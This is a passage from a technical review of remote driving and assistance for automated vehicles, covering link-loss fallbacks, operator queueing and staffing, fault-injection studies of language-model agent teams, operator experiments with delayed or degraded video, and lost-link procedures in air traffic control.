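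Each of these figures is a share of scenes in which someone was already following and the link had already failed, so none of them is a crash frequency. The scenes are not independent, because a pair of cars that stay together for ten seconds counts as a new scene in every frame. All 63 collisions at a reaction time of zero came from a single pair of vehicles.

To estimate a frequency, an analyst would also need to know how often the link fails and how often another vehicle is close behind. Suppose a car loses its link once in 500 hours, another vehicle is close behind a third of the time, and 27% of those cases end in a collision. Another vehicle would hit the car about once every 5,500 hours. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving ten hours a day would have five or six collisions a day. If each car lost its link only once in 50,000 hours, the fleet would have one about every 18 days.

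The choice of reaction time matters just as much. Brettin and colleagues cite 2 seconds for the "overwhelming majority" of drivers and 2.5 seconds from American road-design guidance. Road designers normally choose a value that nearly everyone can meet, so the typical driver probably reacts faster and belongs higher up the table. Some following cars would also brake automatically, but the simulation leaves this out because nobody knows how many have automatic braking switched on.

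The study did not model injuries. Brettin and colleagues cite guidance for car makers that a rear impact above roughly 4 to 10 km/h can cause injury, and add that an impact from a lorry would be much worse. Even if the car is empty, the impact could injure the following driver or push the car onto a pavement. They also argue that these crashes would add to today's total, because human drivers rarely brake hard for no visible reason.

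Brettin and colleagues present the simulation only as a check on whether such collisions are plausible, and it is sufficient for that purpose. A company that claims braking to a standstill is safe on city streets would have to explain why its cars won't have these collisions. It could present data on link failures or adopt a better fallback.

### Remote operation only where the car can stop by itself

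In 2026, Brettin and colleagues proposed allowing remote driving or assistance only in conditions where the vehicle can carry out an adequate minimal risk manoeuvre with no link at all. They call these conditions the teleoperation operational design domain. This domain would normally be larger than the automation's, because bringing a car to a safe stop is easier than completing the trip. Companies often choose where to operate remotely by measuring the network instead.

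A separate onboard system would carry out the manoeuvre and do nothing else. The standard ISO 23793-1 instead treats the manoeuvre as a function of the main automation. Separating them makes sense here because the car requests help when the main automation can't handle the situation.

The proposal would apply the strict safety requirements to the fallback, a system inside the car that engineers can test, and require only ordinary quality management for the mobile network. Car makers assign safety-critical components an integrity level, which determines how rigorously they must develop them. A remote-driving company could hardly meet such a level for a public mobile network, which it does not control.

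At the roadworks, this amounts to the hazard analysis's requirement that the car enter only if it can stop safely at every point along the way. Whether it can depends on the site. In a coned-off city lane at 10 km/h, a following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs a gap of about 4 metres to avoid hitting a car that brakes equally hard. If the fallback can also detect workers, stopping in the lane might be acceptable, though it would block traffic. On a motorway where traffic passes the cones at 80 km/h, the same driver needs 33 metres, and the fallback would probably have to find a refuge. If there isn't one, the car must not enter, however good the link is.

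Requiring a working fallback wherever cars need remote guidance makes some roads unusable. Suppose a city has 100 sets of roadworks. The automation can handle 60 of them alone, and the network is good enough for remote guidance at 35 of the rest. If the fallback works at only 20 of those 35, the company can use 80 sites instead of 95. It also can't use any street that its cars can reach only through an excluded site.

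Weather can also limit when a service is permitted. In one of the paper's examples, the automation can drive on a dry motorway, a remote operator can take over in rain because the fallback still works, and neither can handle snow. The authority might then permit the service in summer but not in winter. Brettin and colleagues would consider exceptions for emergencies, such as rescuing people from a natural disaster.

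They concede that the fallback amounts to a Level 4 automated driving system, which needs no human to take over, although companies often promote remote operation as a way to avoid building one. One author works for Vay, which operates remotely driven cars. Such a company would benefit from not having to guarantee the network, but would also have to fit its cars with far more automation.

The main weakness is the word "adequate". Like the German regulation, the paper does not specify the manoeuvre, so a company could adopt the rule and still define adequacy as braking in a straight line. The car also has to detect when it is leaving the domain. A refuge might be free when the car enters the roadworks but blocked by a parked digger a minute later. Even so, an authority can test the proposal, because engineers can cut the link on a track and check the fallback, whereas they can't test every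 mast on a public network on every busy evening.

### When many cars call at once

Queueing theory gives a first estimate of how often a car has to wait because every operator is busy. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars sends 500 requests an hour, or *λ* = 8.33 a minute. Each request takes an operator one minute on average, so one operator can complete *μ* = 1 request a minute, and *c* = 12 operators are on duty. The workload is *a* = *λ*/*μ* = 8.33, so on average between eight and nine of the 12 operators are busy.

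If requests arrive independently and their durations vary in the way the standard model assumes, the chance of having to wait is

*P* = *X* / (*S* + *X*), where *X* = (*aᶜ*/*c*!) × *c*/(*c* − *a*)

and *S* is the sum of *aᵏ*/*k*! for *k* from 0 to *c* − 1. The mean wait is *P*/(*cμ* − *λ*). About 18% of requests wait, and the mean over all requests is about 3 seconds. The ones that do wait take 16 seconds on average to reach an operator.

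This looks comfortable, but small changes have large effects.

| Situation | Requests that wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 12 operators, 60 seconds per request | 18% | 3 seconds |
| 15 operators, 60 seconds per request | 3% | Under 1 second |
| 12 operators, 75 seconds per request | 54% | 26 seconds |
| 12 operators, 90 seconds per request | Eventually all | Grows without limit |

If a slow link or an unfamiliar scene adds 15 seconds to each request, the mean wait increases about ninefold. If it adds 30 seconds, the work requires 12.5 operators, so the 12 on duty fall steadily behind even though the cars send requests no more often than usual.

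Now suppose that a power cut multiplies the requests by ten, a milder version of the San Francisco blackout. About 83 requests arrive each minute and the operators complete 12, so the backlog initially grows by about 71 a minute. It can't continue at that rate, because a car that is already waiting makes no new requests. Let *N* be the number of stalled cars. Each moving car now asks for help every 12 minutes on average, so

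d*N*/d*t* = (1,000 − *N*)/12 − 12.

About 490 cars are stalled after ten minutes and 790 after half an hour, when the number is growing by fewer than six a minute. It levels off at 856. At that point a car drives for 12 minutes, then waits 70 minutes for one minute of help.

If the power returns after half an hour and requests fall back to their normal rate, the operators still need about two hours to clear the backlog. Keeping up with the surge would have taken 84 operators.

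A real service might do better than calculated, because some cars could work out how to proceed while waiting and leave the queue, and operators could deal first with the cars in the most dangerous places. But the calculation also assumes that a request takes no longer in a blackout than on a normal day, which seems optimistic.

Outsiders can't check the request rate, because all seven companies that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their operators intervene. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) quotes older figures for the robotaxi company Cruise, whose cars needed a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles in San Francisco. At an average of 10 mph, that is two to four requests an hour from each car, or four to eight times the rate in the example. Cruise's operators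 answered 98% of requests within three seconds. In the example, 12 operators would answer about 85% of requests that quickly, and 15 would answer 98%.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports that no jurisdiction required one remote operator per vehicle, so companies could choose their own ratio. The ratios from simulations differ greatly from those in current practice, mainly because the remote staff do different jobs.

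| Job | Vehicles per person | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Driving lorries remotely | About 2 | The lorries can queue for 10 to 15 minutes on average |
| Answering robotaxis' requests | 43 | Waymo's ratio in February 2026 |
| Supervising motorway merges | About 160 | Simulated peak in Los Angeles County, with a quarter of vehicles automated |

*An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) models a lorry fleet by moving from one event to the next, such as a lorry joining the queue or an operator finishing a trip. With 0.45 operators per lorry, the fleet completed more than 95% of its planned distance in the usual time. The result depended on the timetable, since lorries that set off at 8:00 needed fewer operators than those that set off earlier. A lorry that loses its driver among traffic cones can't wait 15 minutes for another, as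 a parked lorry can.

A vehicle merging onto a motorway cannot wait for a free operator, so *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) uses a formula for systems in which a request gets no help if every operator is busy. By that formula, 6% of requests would go unsupervised with the 12 operators in the example above. Reducing that to fewer than one in 10,000 would take 22 operators.

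Hickert and colleagues applied this approach to traffic reconstructed from road-sensor data for 1 August 2018, simulating the whole day at 1,097 merge points in three Californian counties. An automated car needed a supervisor whenever it and another vehicle could both reach the merge point within five seconds. With a quarter of vehicles automated, Los Angeles County needed 8 supervisors on average but 32 at the busiest moment, so a company that staffed for the average would have only a quarter of the people it needed at the peak. Giving every automated car its own supervisor would have required more than 5,000.

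The researchers also simulated cars that share where they are going and make room for merging vehicles. With three-quarters of vehicles automated, this reduced the peak number of supervisors needed in Los Angeles from 67 to 38. But the reduction depends on another link, the one between cars. If that link failed at the busiest moment, the company would immediately need up to 29 more supervisors. Hickert and colleagues did not simulate this failure, but the figure follows from their results.

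They found that pooling the three counties' supervisors further reduced the staff needed, because the counties' demand rarely peaks at the same time. Pooling saved more staff at higher reliability targets. But it also means that all three counties could lose their supervisors at once.

The five-second limit comes from a review of 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation, in which more than 80% of the mean takeover times were below five seconds. Even when the mean is below five seconds, many drivers may take longer. Hickert and colleagues left breaks, recovery time between tasks and other human factors to future work, so their ratio is closer to a minimum staffing level than to a rota.

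An operator's average workload is a poor guide to peak demand, even with a small group of robots. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots learning to handle test tubes would occupy one operator for 31% of the time, but warns that this average does not limit how many alerts can occur at once. Two or more robots would need help at the same time about 4% of the time if their needs were independent, but a shared fault could cause all ten to need it at once.

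*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) applies a theory of staffing for requests that arrive together to driverless taxis. The staffing target is a one in 1,000 chance that all operators are busy. Even with batches of 500 requests, a fleet of 1,000 taxis would need at most one operator per car. That limit is far too high for a company whose business depends on having one operator for every 40 cars. Hiring for the worst batch would be wasteful, so the better solution is a car that can wait safely or leave the road without help.

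### Injecting faults into teams of software agents

Researchers can't deliberately drop messages thousands of times in a real control centre, but they can in a team of software agents. Several have done this with large language models, the technology behind chatbots, by giving each agent a role and letting the agents exchange written messages. The tasks are mostly office work and programming, with no people in the team, so the failure rates don't carry over to driving. The experiments can still show how a team's structure affects what happens when one part fails.

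In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of team on 100 tasks, running each task with and without a message fault. The faults removed, delayed, corrupted or truncated messages, or replaced them with old ones. In the first kind of team, a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes to a verifier and then to a decision-maker. The second adds a direct path from the worker to the decision-maker. In the third, a supervisor delegates to the worker and checks the result. The researchers confirmed that the fault had reached its target in 15,882 runs.

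The task failed in 80% of those runs. Every run contained a fault, so, as in the braking study, this figure does not measure how often the task would fail in use, and the comparison between teams is more informative. The team with the second path completed 53% of its tasks despite the fault, while the other two completed about 3% each. Replacing the language model recovered less than 5% of failures, while adding the second path recovered 19% to 27%.

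The second path's advantage comes partly from the experiment's design. The software copied the worker's evidence onto the second path before injecting the fault, so that copy always arrived intact. When the fault struck before the paths divided, the advantage almost vanished. A check that rejected bad evidence and requested it again had the same limit. In 18 runs of the simple chain with corrupted evidence, none succeeded without the check and all 18 did with it. When the fault also corrupted the replacement, none succeeded even with the check. For remote driving, this implies that a second network helps if the first one fails, but not if both carry the same frozen picture.

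Incomplete messages were the hardest to notice. When a fault removed part of a message, 76% of the failures gave no immediate warning, whereas no failure was silent when the final evidence never arrived. The second path reduced silent failures only from 17.6% of runs to 16.6%. Some of these failures are less serious than others. In one case, the team gave the right answer, but the run counted as a failure because the supporting evidence was missing. That standard may be too strict for a web search, but it is reasonable for a safety decision, because a team that guesses correctly once may guess wrong the next time.

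In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) corrupted one agent in a team instead of a message. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted errors into its output. Performance fell least in hierarchical teams, by 5.5%, compared with 10.5% in flat teams and 23.7% in chains. In the message-loss study, by contrast, hierarchical teams did no better than a chain.

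The two results are compatible because the teams differ, although they share a label. The judge in Huang and colleagues' hierarchical teams usually saw answers from several agents and could notice an odd one, whereas the supervisor in Zhou and colleagues' experiment relied on a single worker. The results seem to depend on whether the person or program making the decision has a second, independent source. A certifier should therefore ask how information actually travels, because an organisation chart won't show this.

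Huang and colleagues also tried adding an inspector that reviews messages and letting agents challenge one another, which together recovered up to 96% of the lost performance. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are badly outdated, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Faulty agents don't always do harm. In one debating team, inserted errors improved the result by up to 12%, which suggests that the disagreement made the other agents check their work.

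*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) compares teams of language-model agents with teams of traditional agents when some members are "Byzantine", meaning that they may do anything, including send false information. The language-model teams were more reliable across various network structures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026) simulates drones that drop out partway through a task. Raising the failure rate in the tests had little effect, because the software had trained with teams of different sizes and had already practised with smaller ones. Dropouts are a fairly easy case, though, because a missing drone doesn't mislead the others.

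The timing of a fault matters too. Random faults mostly occur when little is at stake, so they make a system look more robust than it is. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, trained one program to choose which agent fails and when, and another to control what the failed agent does. Teams that trained against these programs performed up to 117% better in a combat game and up to 21% better in a game of tag. Engineers could use the same kind of search to find the worst moment to cut a car's link, which at the roadworks might be when a worker steps out from behind a van.

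### Making a simulation credible to an authority

An authority first has to know what the applicant wants to conclude. The braking study needs only plausible drivers, because it aims to show that a collision can happen. A company claiming that collisions happen less than once per million hours would need accurate distributions of reaction times, following distances and link failures, and evidence that those distributions apply to the streets where it operates.

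The code must then be verified to confirm that it does what its description says. An independent reader could resolve the doubt about the term in the intelligent driver model in an hour, but only with access to the code. Fault injection needs a similar check that the fault occurred. Zhou and colleagues excluded 318 runs in which the task ended before the fault reached its target. Counting these as survived faults would have made the teams look slightly more robust. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that records normal and faulty runs in the same format, so that an assessor can compare them step by step.

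Validation is harder because it requires real events that the engineers did not use to build the model. Hickert and colleagues could compare their simulated traffic with road sensor data, but nobody was remotely supervising merges in 2018, so they had no real operator workload to compare with their model's. A robotaxi company, by contrast, can check its queueing model against its own logs. If the model predicts a ten-minute backlog for a real surge but the actual backlog lasted an hour, the company should not use the model to set staffing levels.

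Assumptions about people need the most scrutiny. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulates robots that need staff to load and unload them. Once the researchers scheduled the staff time that the robots require, the result reversed, and every robot fleet they tested delivered later than human porters alone. With two robots, the share of urgent deliveries that were late rose by 0.82 percentage points. A model of remote assistance that does not account for the operator's time could be wrong in the same way.

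The 95% confidence interval for that increase is narrow, at 0.70 to 0.95 points, but such an interval normally covers only the random variation between runs. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026), another simulation study, notes that its intervals omit uncertainty about the inputs. In the queueing example, a million simulated hours would estimate the mean wait to within a fraction of a second, while a 15-second error in the time per request would change it from 3 seconds to 26. An applicant should therefore vary each doubtful input over its plausible range and report where the conclusion changes. For the 12 operators, the conclusion changes at 86 seconds per request, beyond which they can no longer keep up. The company can then measure how long its operators take per request when the picture is poor and they have already been working for ten hours.

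## Experiments on operators with degraded links

Experiments with operators can measure how people act when their information is poor, which simulations of remote operation need as input. The same experiments validate the operator's interface. Engineers can verify without an operator that a warning appears half a second after the video stops, but validating the warning requires testing whether an operator who is busy steering between cones notices it and responds correctly.

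Good results with a healthy link don't carry over to a degraded one. For example, when the car is standing still and nothing nearby is moving, a frozen picture looks exactly like a live one. An operator who has used the interface all day without trouble could send the car forward based on a picture that froze ten seconds ago.

### A test plan for the roadworks

Suppose a company wants its operators to drive the car through roadworks at up to 10 km/h. It could seat them at the real console, connect the console to a simulator or to a car on a closed track, and put the link into each of these states:

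| Link state | What the experimenters do | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Leave the usual delay | Guide the car through |
| Delayed | Add a constant 300 ms | Slow down, or stop if the delay exceeds the company's limit |
| Jittery | Add 300 ms on average, varying by 100 ms either way | Slow down, or stop if the picture becomes too erratic |
| Frozen picture | Repeat the last frame while commands still get through | Stop the car at once |
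| One-way loss | Block commands while the video continues | Recognise that the car is stopping by itself, and report the fault |
| Total loss | Cut both directions | Follow the lost-link procedure, such as phoning the site manager |
| Recovery | Restore the link after 20 seconds, with a worker now in the path | Check the scene again before moving |

The tasks should test control, judgement and reaction to surprises. An operator could steer round a tight bend and stop at a line, choose between two openings when workers have just closed one, and react to a dummy that moves out from behind a van. *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), a field test of a bird's-eye view for remote drivers, used similar cone-marked turns and stopping lines with a full-size vehicle. For remote assistance, the operator would approve a path instead of steering.

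Seven states and three tasks make 21 runs per operator. At five minutes each, these would take nearly two hours, which is about the limit for one session. Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026), in *Driving Through the Network*, cut their simulator study from ten drives to five after the first participant's session took up to three hours.

The order of the runs and the layout of the cones should vary, because people learn where the hazards are. *Operating in the Unknown* (Jernberg and Andersson, 2025), a Swedish simulator study, quotes a participant who on the last lap "hit the brakes everywhere I knew a car could come". That driver would appear to cope well with whatever delay came last.

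Operators also learn to expect faults. Most runs should therefore be normal, and the experimenters should analyse each operator's first fault separately, because it most resembles a surprise in service. With 25 operators, though, only five would meet each of the five faults (delay, jitter, frozen picture, one-way loss and total loss) first. If all five coped with a given fault, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 14% would take 100 operators, even if all of them coped. A company could collect first encounters at little cost by including an unannounced fault in every new operator's training.

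The participants should resemble the company's own staff. Trautmannsheimer's 25 participants came mostly from a university and had a mean age of 27.5, and 21 of them were men. The researchers defend this by arguing that future operators will be young and technologically literate. That may be true, but a student is not equivalent to a trained operator near the end of a long shift. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), which analysed safety drivers' interventions in Las Vegas, concluded that remote drivers need targeted training. The experiment should therefore use people who have completed the company's training, and test some of them at the end of a shift.

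### What to measure

Time to notice runs from the start of the fault to the operator's first response, such as braking or pressing a button to report it. At 10 km/h, the car travels 2.8 metres for every second the operator fails to notice a frozen picture. The experimenters must define the correct action before each run, or they may be tempted to accept whatever the operators did. Task error includes the number of cones hit, the distance past the stopping line and the closest approach to the dummy.

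Most researchers measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index. After a run, participants rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their own performance, effort and frustration. The studies below use scales ranging from 7 to 20 points, so scores are comparable only within a study. A rating given after the run may also miss a few seconds of overload during it.

Situation awareness is harder to measure. In a freeze-and-ask test, the experimenters stop the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask questions with known answers. At the roadworks they might ask where the nearest worker is, whether the car is moving, how old the last picture was and what the car would do if the link failed now. The test interrupts the task, and its questions may teach operators what to watch. Self-ratings avoid both problems, but an operator who doesn't know that the picture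 is old will probably report excellent awareness. Experimenters should therefore use freeze-and-ask in experiments where the picture freezes.

The company should choose one or two main measures in advance, as Trautmannsheimer and colleagues recommend. Comparing the normal link with the six other link states, on three tasks and five measures, gives 90 comparisons. Four or five of these would look significant at the usual 5% level even if the link made no difference.

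### Delay, jitter and poor pictures

The Swedish researchers found that people often fail to notice delay. In three simulator experiments, 114 participants drove urban and rural routes with total delays between 74 and 289 milliseconds, while cars pulled out in front of them and a child ran out from behind a bus. Of the 88 participants who were not told about the delay, only three said they had felt it change, and two of them competed in online racing. The others blamed tiredness, stiff brakes or sensitive steering, or thought they were improving with practice.

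In two of the experiments, participants felt less in control at the longest delay but drove about as well as before. The 26 people who knew the delay did no better. These results are fairly reassuring about ordinary driving with a constant delay below 300 milliseconds. In a fourth experiment, 18 people remotely drove a real vehicle on a track at delays of 155, 295 and 495 milliseconds. Most noticed the longest delay, and according to preliminary results they found it significantly more demanding.

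*The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) found a clearer effect when people steered a mobile robot. Delay explained about two-thirds of the variation in speed, after allowing for differences between participants. Speed and accuracy first fell significantly between delays of 200 and 300 milliseconds. The researchers call this range a threshold, but their statistics imply only ten participants, and a larger study might have detected a loss at a shorter delay.

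Delay figures from different studies can also mean different things. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues added 100 or 300 milliseconds of delay to a simulator in Munich. They measured the simulator's own delay, from turning the steering wheel to seeing the result on the screen, at 413 milliseconds. Their "300 ms" condition therefore had a total delay of about 700 milliseconds, more than twice the longest delay in the Swedish simulators. Participants could still drive continuously in that condition, at an average of about 20 km/h, although Jernberg and Andersson report a view in the literature that continuous driving is impossible above 700 milliseconds.

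The Munich study also compressed the video to either 2,000 or 500 kilobits per second. Each of the 25 participants drove with all four combinations of delay and video quality, and in a best case with no added delay and 9,000 kilobits per second. The scenarios included roadworks, a rolling obstacle and pedestrians leaving a bus. The longer delay made drivers reverse the steering more often. At 500 kilobits per second, the reported rates imply about 7 crashes in 25 drives with the shorter delay and 16 with the longer one. The ratio is 2.29 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 7.55), so the result is compatible with anything from a reduction of nearly a third to a more than sevenfold increase.

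Trautmannsheimer and colleagues call the longer delay acceptable when combined with the better picture, because average speed stayed within 2 km/h of the best case. Speed seems to be the wrong criterion, because a driver who keeps the same speed with a longer delay travels further before any correction takes effect. The study is also too small to rule out a large increase in crashes.

They also conclude that heart rate reveals overload earlier than questionnaires do, since workload ratings rose clearly only between the best and worst conditions. But the published heart data conflict. In the reference condition, the average heart rate is 66 beats per minute, while the average interval between beats is 0.65 seconds, which implies 92 beats per minute. In the model, both figures also rise with delay, although a faster heart has shorter intervals. A company should not rely on heart monitors to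 protect its operators until someone resolves the conflict.

Real networks combine several faults. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Network Latency in Level 4 Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, compared a good link with one that had a 300-millisecond round trip, jitter of 100 milliseconds either way and 2% packet loss. Another vehicle cut in front of the simulated car. With the poor link, the share of large steering inputs rose from 55% to 76%, and the car strayed out of its lane more often even before the other vehicle appeared. After the vehicle cut in, operators looked around more widely with the good link but scanned a narrower area with the poor one. This is a reason to test recovery separately, since an operator may still not be looking where the worker is after the picture is restored.

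The 51 people in that study's sample were passengers. Only six trained staff members did the driving, so the results may largely reflect those drivers' habits, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. They also selected their findings from 1,422 candidate measures, which can pick up chance differences. Because they worsened delay, jitter and packet loss together, they can't tell which one caused the problems.

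*Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier studies that support the Law Commission's warning about jitter. Designers could reduce jitter by briefly holding early video frames so that every frame appears with the same delay. This makes the delay longer overall, and the planned tests could show whether operators benefit.

The vehicle adds its own delay, which a simulator misses if its car responds instantly. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), steering commands took up to 750 milliseconds to have an effect, largely because of the car's control system and steering. The researchers considered the car safe only below 20 km/h, a speed at which it travels about 4 metres in 750 milliseconds.

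*Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026) varied delay, jitter, packet loss and bandwidth one at a time while people controlled a surgical robot that works inside blood vessels. Their ratings of picture quality stayed near 4 out of 5 as delay and jitter increased, but fell to 1 or 2 with packet loss. Reducing the bandwidth from 40 to 30 megabits per second cut the rating from 4 to 1, so a test with widely spaced bandwidth settings would not show where the picture fails. For 14 of the 16 participants, confidence depended more on picture quality than on delay. A sharp but late picture could therefore make an operator overconfident.

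Trautmannsheimer and colleagues summarise three older studies. Neumeier and colleagues (2019) found that when people steered between traffic cones, a delay of 150 milliseconds did little harm but 300 did clear harm. In simpler or slower tasks, 300 was often tolerable. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found that participants disliked moderate compression even though it didn't slow their reactions, and that stronger compression did slow them. Luck and colleagues (2006) found that it made no difference which direction of a robot's link was delayed. Direction probably does matter when the link is completely lost one way, since an operator who loses the picture needs to stop the car, and one who can't send commands is unable to.

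### Air traffic controllers and lost links

When a remotely piloted aircraft loses its command link, nobody can steer it, and air traffic controllers have to keep other aircraft away from it. *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2020) tested how quickly controllers need to know where the aircraft will go. Ten active controllers from seven US centres handled simulated high-altitude traffic. They received the aircraft's planned route one or four minutes after it signalled a lost link, and it turned onto that route two or four minutes later. The route reached them by voice from the aircraft's pilot, on paper, or automatically on their screens.

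| How the route arrived | Mean time to the final route entry | Effort, 1–10 | Frustration, 1–10 | Self-rated situation awareness, 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's voice | 228 seconds | 5.4 | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| Paper | 110 seconds | 4.6 | 3.0 | 8.4 |
| Automatically | 63 seconds | 3.5 | 2.1 | 9.4 |

Many controllers had not finished entering the route when the aircraft turned after two minutes, especially those who had received it by voice. Thompson and colleagues recommend delivering the route within two minutes and allowing at least four more before the turn. For voice delivery, four minutes leaves only 12 seconds to spare on average, so some controllers would still be late. The researchers accept that the times probably need to be longer without automation.

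The experiment provides better evidence about workload than about collisions, because aircraft came too close together only three times and the one with the lost link was never involved. Each controller also worked without the assistant who often sits alongside in a real centre. This isolates the effect on one person, but the measured times are probably longer than a full team would take.

An older NASA simulation appears to contradict these results. In *UAS Contingency Management*, Fern, Rorie and Shively had 12 retired controllers manage busy traffic near Los Angeles that included one drone. In some runs the drone lost its link and either turned back after one or eight minutes or continued on course and changed altitude. In others it made an emergency landing. The researchers found no significant effect on separation between aircraft, workload or situation awareness.

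That does not show that the emergencies were harmless. Controllers lost the required separation 0.83 times per run when the drone turned back after a minute, and 0.46 times when it made an emergency landing. With 12 participants, a difference of that size could be real or due to chance. The researchers could have set a maximum acceptable increase beforehand and tested whether the data excluded anything larger. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues did this for speed, but not for crashes. An average of 0.6 losses of separation in 17 minutes also suggests that the task was hard even without a lost link, which would make any added effect difficult to see.

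Fern and colleagues tried to preserve surprise. They explained to the controllers in general terms what drones do after losing a link, but did not say that a drone would lose its link. However, eight of the ten runs contained an emergency, so the controllers must soon have expected one.

Controllers need less time if they already know the route. In another simulation, the FAA built lost-link routes into the published procedures for flying near airports, and controllers rated the procedures effective. The two generals lacked this kind of prior agreement. The timer that declares a link lost also needs testing with people. *Impact of the Frequency of Lost Links on Air Traffic Controllers' Performance* (Strybel, Battiste and colleagues, 2019) compared a short and a long timer to see how the number of declared losses affects controllers.

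Such simulations are expensive, which keeps them small. Unmanned Airspace's *Real-time simulation at DLR demonstrates RPAS integration in Düsseldorf approach* describes one in which four controllers and six remote pilots completed 32 runs in four days. The repeated runs help compare conditions, but they still show how only four controllers work.

Combinations of failures receive even less testing. In July 2026, the air-taxi developer Wisk (2026) announced that a simulation with NASA had shown that one supervisor could feasibly oversee three autonomous aircraft. Brinkmann reports that some scenarios gave the supervisor more than one emergency at a time, which is the right thing to test. But Wisk declined to say how many flights it had simulated, so outsiders can't tell how much evidence there is.

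The roadworks plan has the same difficulty. Adding night and day, rested and tired operators, and quiet and busy control rooms would turn its 21 combinations into 168. If 25 operators completed 21 runs each, there would be about three runs per combination. It would be better to use the hazard analysis to choose a few dangerous combinations and test those many times. An obvious candidate is a frozen picture during a power cut, with a tired operator and other cars waiting.

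### Displays that help with delay

The simplest remedy is to show the operator how old the picture is. If the car stamps each frame with the time, as the expiring-command design requires, a console with a synchronised clock can display the age of the newest frame. This number keeps rising when the picture freezes, whereas an average delay calculated from received frames would stay misleadingly low.

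The evidence for telling operators about delay is mixed. In the Swedish simulators, people who knew about the delay said they drove more defensively, but they performed much like everyone else. In the real vehicle, some of those who noticed unexplained changes became frustrated and almost hostile. Jernberg and Andersson infer that operators need clear information about latency. That is sensible, but their experiments compared constant delays and did not test whether displaying the picture's age helps operators notice that it has frozen. An experiment could test this by freezing the picture of a stationary car, with and without the display, and measuring how many operators try to drive off.

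A predictive display shows where the car will be when the next command takes effect, so the operator can steer from that position. Han and colleagues recommend such displays but have not yet tested them. Zhao, Nybacka and colleagues developed a predictor that reduced the error in delayed driving signals by nearly 25% compared with earlier methods, using data from people driving a real car through slalom and lane-following courses. It remains to be seen whether operators drive better as a result. Even a perfect prediction of the car's movement would not show a worker who has stepped into the lane since the last frame.

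Showing operators the uncertainty in a worker's position could help. If a frame is 0.6 seconds old and a worker walks at 1.5 metres per second, the worker may be up to 0.9 metres from where the picture shows them. The console could draw a circle of that radius around the worker and enlarge it until a new frame arrives. The experiments above did not test such a display. One risk is that several growing circles would cover the narrow lane and operators would learn to ignore them.

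Designers can also replace direct steering with trajectory guidance, in which the operator draws a path and the car follows it using its own controls. According to *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024), this greatly reduces the effects of latency but can lengthen the interaction and may add to the operator's workload. In *Trajectory Guidance* (2024), a test with a real vehicle, operators needed time to plan, but the car then drove more smoothly and possibly faster than under direct control.

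The trajectory-guidance car also started its fallback when it detected a lost connection, with a detection threshold of 80 milliseconds. Such a short threshold might stop the car repeatedly on a link with the jitter that Han and colleagues simulated.

### The free corridor

Researchers in Munich proposed the free corridor for cases where the link is lost completely. It is an overlay on the operator's video that shows the path the car would follow while braking if the connection failed at that moment. The operator must always keep this path clear so that the car can stop within it if the link fails. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) lists later variants, including a "safe corridor" and a "predictive corridor".

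The idea is attractive because the operator checks the fallback path before it is needed, while the link still works. The car must still be able to steer along that path, but it doesn't have to choose one by itself. The overlay also has to allow for delay. If the video is 300 milliseconds old, a car travelling at 10 km/h is 0.8 metres ahead of where the picture shows it.

Brettin and colleagues ask how long the corridor should be. At 10 km/h, the car in the earlier example needs only about 2.4 metres, which an operator can probably keep clear even among cones. At 50 km/h, it needs 28 metres with firm braking and 57 with gentle braking. An operator who had to keep 57 metres clear on a city street might drive unreasonably slowly, and keeping that distance clear may be impossible on bends, at roadworks or beside parked cars. A shorter corridor forces the car to brake harder, which increases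 the danger from traffic behind. The overlay does not warn the following driver.

The corridor may also be empty when the link fails, but a worker hidden by a van can walk into it before the car stops. At 10 km/h, the car takes about 1.2 seconds to react and stop, while the worker walks 1.8 metres. The operator would therefore need to see that much clear space on each side of the corridor, and few coned-off lanes offer it. At 50 km/h, braking at the 3.41 m/s² of the earlier simulation takes about four seconds, and the worker can walk 6 metres in that time. Brettin and colleagues note that human drivers and automated cars also struggle with hidden pedestrians. An alert operator with a working link can at least react when the person appears, but a car that blindly follows the corridor would need its own pedestrian detection to do so.

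Experimenters do not need to cut the link to measure how well operators keep the corridor clear. They can record every run and calculate how much of the time the corridor was obstructed. If it was obstructed 2% of the time, about one link loss in 50 would send the car towards an obstacle, provided that obstacles and link losses are unrelated. They may be related at roadworks, where a lorry that pulls across the lane can also block the signal.

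## Experiments in which a pilot or the automation fails

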